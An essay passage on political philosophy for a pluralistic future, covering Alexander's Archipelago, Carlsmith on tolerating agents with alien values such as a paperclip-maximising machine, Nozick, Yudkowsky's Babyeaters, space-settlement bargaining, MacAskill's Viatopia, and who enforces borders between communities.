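Children are the hardest case. A Christian couple might have a daughter who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She can go to a UniGov embassy and fly to an island that suits her better, but only if she knows that she can. UniGov therefore enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends a teacher to every community to tell children about the other islands and how to reach them.

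Liberals disagree about how much protection children need. *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration* distinguishes liberals who value toleration most from those who value personal autonomy most. The two groups tend to disagree about cases such as *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the United States Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The first group tends to think the state has no wrong to correct as long as people can leave, while the second wants the state to step in when, for example, a community limits what girls may study. Alexander's compulsory class is closer to the second view, because a right to leave is of little use to children who don't know about other places to live.

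### Paperclips in the back garden

The people on these islands are all human. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith considers how we should treat agents with much stranger values, including machines. Clippy is his name for the machine whose only goal is paperclips.

Carlsmith separates two fears about such machines. One is that they will kill people, steal their property and overthrow governments. The other is that they will gain power and use the future's resources for things we consider worthless. Strong, familiar norms against killing and theft permit forceful self-defence, but it is much less clear what those norms allow against someone who merely wants to use resources differently.

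Carlsmith imagines a sect of humans who love paperclips. They are kind, obey the law and spend their own money on paperclips, which they stack in their garages. Carlsmith thinks a liberal society should leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. He uses the term "meddling preferences" for wishes about what other people do with what is properly theirs. Most of us have some, but they don't entitle us to take over a neighbour's property.

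Through honest work and fair trade, the sect's members then become richer and more numerous than everyone else combined, and most of the galaxies will eventually become paperclips. Everyone else keeps a large and secure territory. Carlsmith considers this a catastrophic waste but not an invasion. He thinks other people are allowed to compete with the sect for unclaimed galaxies, but not to treat its members like an invading army.

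This seems right about the imaginary sect, but only because Carlsmith specifies that its members will keep respecting the law once nobody can force them to. Nobody could be that sure about a real group, and promises often fail after power shifts. People who watch a rival gain power peacefully have some reason to fear an attack later. That fear can justify safeguards, but not a first strike against people who have done nothing wrong.

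Carlsmith also thinks some machines should have a say in the future. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed using a very advanced machine to carry out what humans would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, so far as their wishes agreed. He wanted to consult all of humanity, not just the programmers, partly out of fairness. Carlsmith argues the same reasons apply to any machines that already share the world with us and whose interests matter morally. If the programmers may exclude machines for having different values, they could exclude most humans for the same reason.

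He doesn't extend this tolerance to machines that want to murder people, or to anyone who wants to torture victims or own suffering slaves. He also gives a practical reason for including the others. There may be a period when humans and machines have roughly comparable power, and the prospect of a fair share could give machines an incentive to work with us. Yudkowsky usually expects one side to end up with all the power, which would remove this practical reason.

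Carlsmith admits that respect for boundaries isn't enough for a good future. Everyone's property could be safe in a universe that no longer had love, joy or even consciousness. People who value these things need enough power to preserve them.

### What a border can and can't settle

Nozick divided utopians into three kinds. "Existential" utopians want their ideal community for themselves and anyone else it attracts. "Missionary" utopians hope to persuade everyone to live as they do but won't force them. "Imperialistic" utopians are willing to use force. The first two kinds can accept the framework. Nozick replied to the third that you can't satisfy everyone, especially people who will be dissatisfied unless everyone agrees.

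That reply works against someone who wants to force a neighbour to pray, but less well against someone who wants to stop the neighbour from beating his children. Both want to interfere across a border, but only the second is protecting a third person. The table shows how well different parties would do if they divided the future into separate regions.

| What a party wants | Does its own region satisfy it? |
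|---|---|
| To follow its own way of life | Yes, if the region is large and safe enough |
| As many galaxies as possible | Only in proportion to its share |
| Many different ways of life | Yes, if the regions stay different |
| Everyone to share its faith | No, though it can go on persuading people |
| No suffering anywhere | No, if suffering continues in other regions |

Suppose humans and Babyeaters each keep their own stars and promise never to cross the border. The Babyeaters get most of what they want, because they can carry on their tradition. But humans get almost nothing, because the Babyeaters' children still die in agony, which is what humans wanted to stop.

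Carlsmith allows outsiders to cross a boundary to prevent a worse violation inside it, such as child abuse in a private home or genocide within a country. Outsiders could therefore intervene to protect the Babyeaters' children, who never agreed to be eaten. UniGov's rules would also end the tradition, because children free to leave would all do so. Carlsmith accepts that liberal tolerance is itself a moral position. The Babyeaters couldn't regard it as neutral, since it would forbid what they value most.

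But the Super Happies make the same argument about human children, who never agreed to feel pain. One possible test is whether the children will grow up able to leave, which requires that they survive, keep a sound mind and learn about other ways to live. Babyeater children fail this test because their parents eat them, while human children pass because as adults they could choose to give up pain. The test would therefore allow humans to rescue the Babyeaters' children, but would not allow the Super Happies to alter everyone on Earth.

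The Super Happies could object that a choice at eighteen does nothing for a ten-year-old with a broken finger. They would have a point, because the test protects people's ability to choose their lives but does little about suffering along the way. Humans could answer much of the objection by giving children better painkillers, without altering their brains.

### Suffering reducers and settlers

A similar conflict arises over space settlement. Under the terms in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, suffering reducers accept settlement and settlers make it humane. A simple calculation shows why this can be better than dividing space between the two groups.

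Suppose settlers want to occupy 100 worlds and value each at 1. Without safeguards, each settled world would contain 10 units of suffering. Safeguards would cut that to 3 but reduce each world's value to the settlers by a tenth. A second group, the suffering reducers, would leave every world empty if it could. If the two groups fought, each would have an even chance of winning. For simplicity, assume the fight would destroy nothing.

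| Arrangement | Worth to settlers | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Fight at even odds | 50 | 500 |
| 50 worlds each, no safeguards | 50 | 500 |
| Settle 100 worlds with safeguards | 90 | 300 |
| Settle 60 worlds with safeguards | 54 | 180 |

Dividing the worlds equally gains neither side anything. The reducers keep 50 worlds empty, but they can do nothing about the suffering on the other 50. Both sides do better if they agree on how the settlers will behave rather than on who owns which worlds. They would still have to bargain over how many worlds to settle, since the settlers prefer 100 and the reducers prefer 60.

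The reducers would need to inspect the settled worlds, so the settlers would have to let them in. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that cooperation by large organisations and governments is often hard to verify, because the effects of their policies are diffuse and costly to measure. Refusing to help settlers who break the terms won't achieve much once they are out of reach, so the reducers should insist on working safeguards before the ships leave.

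### Leaving the final choice for later

Rivals may not need to settle the whole future at once. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill argues that we should aim for an intermediate state from which society can find its way to a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. He compares this to a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants but knows that a good education will keep her options open.

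MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and try to build it, but many past utopias look appalling to us, and he expects ours to look just as bad to wiser descendants. Others follow the philosopher Karl Popper and solve the most urgent problems one by one. MacAskill sees much merit in this but thinks it gives too little guidance when advanced AI creates many huge problems at once.

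MacAskill looks for things a society would need whatever its goals, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge and ways of avoiding war. Forethought also suggests keeping a wide range of futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and designing debates so that better arguments win over time. MacAskill presents the list as provisional. He and Ord earlier promoted a "long reflection", a stable period in which people would debate what the best society would be, but he now treats it as only one proposal for the intermediate state.

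Rival parties could accept this plan without agreeing on which future to aim for, but they would need some confidence in the process. A hedonist who expected free debate to lead people away from hedonism might not think such a society was heading toward a good future. The plan therefore suits people who think they might be wrong but offers little to those who are certain.

Rivals could also make agreements that expire. MacAskill's *Better Futures* lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open. For example, humans and the pleasure side might agree to settle only nearby stars for a century and leave everything else untouched.

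If the agreement expires unless both sides renew it, neither can hold the other to it forever, whereas an agreement that lasts until both cancel it lets the side that benefits more keep it going. Only people whose values the agreement hasn't changed should vote on renewal, since a population converted during a trial would want to make it permanent. An exit clause must also leave each side able to live on its own, because humans would gain little from a right to withdraw if the pleasure side owned all the ships.

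Delay can also do harm, however. Forethought asks whether to speed up AI to cure disease and bring abundance sooner, or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. Some people would die while others reflected, and in Yudkowsky's story a century of reflection would mean another century of children being eaten. Waiting also favours those who prefer the status quo, so a party may call for more reflection only because it currently has the advantage.

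A truce can also collapse before anyone reaches a decision. If it has a 0.5 percent chance of failing each year, it has about a 61 percent chance of lasting a century. If the yearly chance of failure is 0.01 percent, its chance of lasting that long rises to 99 percent. A long delay therefore makes sense only once the world is very safe, which is one reason MacAskill includes very low levels of catastrophic risk on his list.

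People don't have to put off everything. Stopping torture now leaves nearly every good future open, but altering a whole species or handing out all the galaxies may rule out most of them, so those decisions can wait much longer.

### When one community outgrows the others

A fair division may not stay fair. Suppose two communities of a million people share a government, and one grows by 2 percent a year while the other stays the same size. The growing community has two thirds of the population after about 35 years and 88 percent after a century. If votes are proportional to population and a two-thirds majority can change the constitution, the growing community can legally abolish the border within two generations.

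The problem would be worse with machines. A community that could copy its members might create enough voters within hours to win any election, so giving machines a share of the future can't simply mean giving each copy a vote.

The two communities could limit population growth or fix each community's share of votes and resources at the start. With fixed shares, each member of the growing community would have only about a seventh as much after a century as each founder had. That seems fair to the neighbours and to parents who chose large families, but it is less fair to the children, who didn't choose to be born into a crowded community.

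Migration raises a similar problem. If people who leave take nothing with them, many can't afford to go. But in the Slate Star Codex essay, Alexander worries about parents who move to a high-tax island for its excellent schools and leave once their children have finished. He proposes that such families pay extra tax in their new home. The money might go to UniGov rather than the old community, so that a lesbian daughter who left wouldn't have to support the people who oppressed her.

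Nozick thought free choices would upset any fixed pattern of ownership. In his best-known example, money is divided in whatever way you consider fair, and then a million fans each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain. Chamberlain is now $250,000 richer, and everyone paid willingly. Restoring the original division would mean taking money from him, and doing so again each time people's choices upset it. The rich paperclip sect could use the same argument to defend keeping its warehouses.

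John Rawls, the American political philosopher whose theory Nozick was attacking, replied that taxes and limits don't upset anyone's fair expectations if people know about them in advance. On this view, Chamberlain earned the money knowing the tax rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers on Nozick's behalf that circumstances change unpredictably, so the rules would have to as well.

Communities can avoid part of this dispute by letting wealth vary with people's choices while requiring every community's consent to change the borders or the right to leave. The paperclip sect could then grow very rich, but it could not vote to abolish its neighbours. However, a single community could also block a change that all the others needed.

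### Who enforces the borders?

Someone has to enforce all these rules. UniGov has the strongest army in the archipelago, so anyone who captured it could impose their values on every island at once. In Alexander's story, it burns the city of any community that stops a daughter from leaving, which would harm the other children living there. It also appoints a teacher in every community. Outside control over teachers was one of the warning signs of a hidden conversion, and this remains true even when the lessons are about freedom.

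Kukathas avoids some of this danger by having no single authority, but then nobody can be sure of rescuing a child from a cruel island. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that communities willing to leave others alone could learn to defend themselves together against those that aren't. A shared defence would be harder to capture than a central army, but it would be slower to act, and its members might disagree about what counts as an attack.

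The enforcer must also decide how open borders should be. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, describes two dangers. If borders are too open, one expansionist culture may spread until no others are left, perhaps helped by propaganda that AI tailors to each person. If communities shut out foreign ideas to prevent this, they may also trap their own people. UniGov tries to avoid both dangers by restricting broadcasts while letting people travel, but travellers still bring ideas with them.

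Ramsahoye adds that advanced AI might let a state design its members so that they never want to leave. UniGov could then keep its embassies open and its tickets free, but nobody would use them. Someone would have to enforce a ban on communities engineering their members' contentment, a version of the restriction Nozick placed on his imagined worlds. Inspectors would also have to distinguish this engineering from an ordinary happy upbringing, since few people from either background would ask for a ticket.
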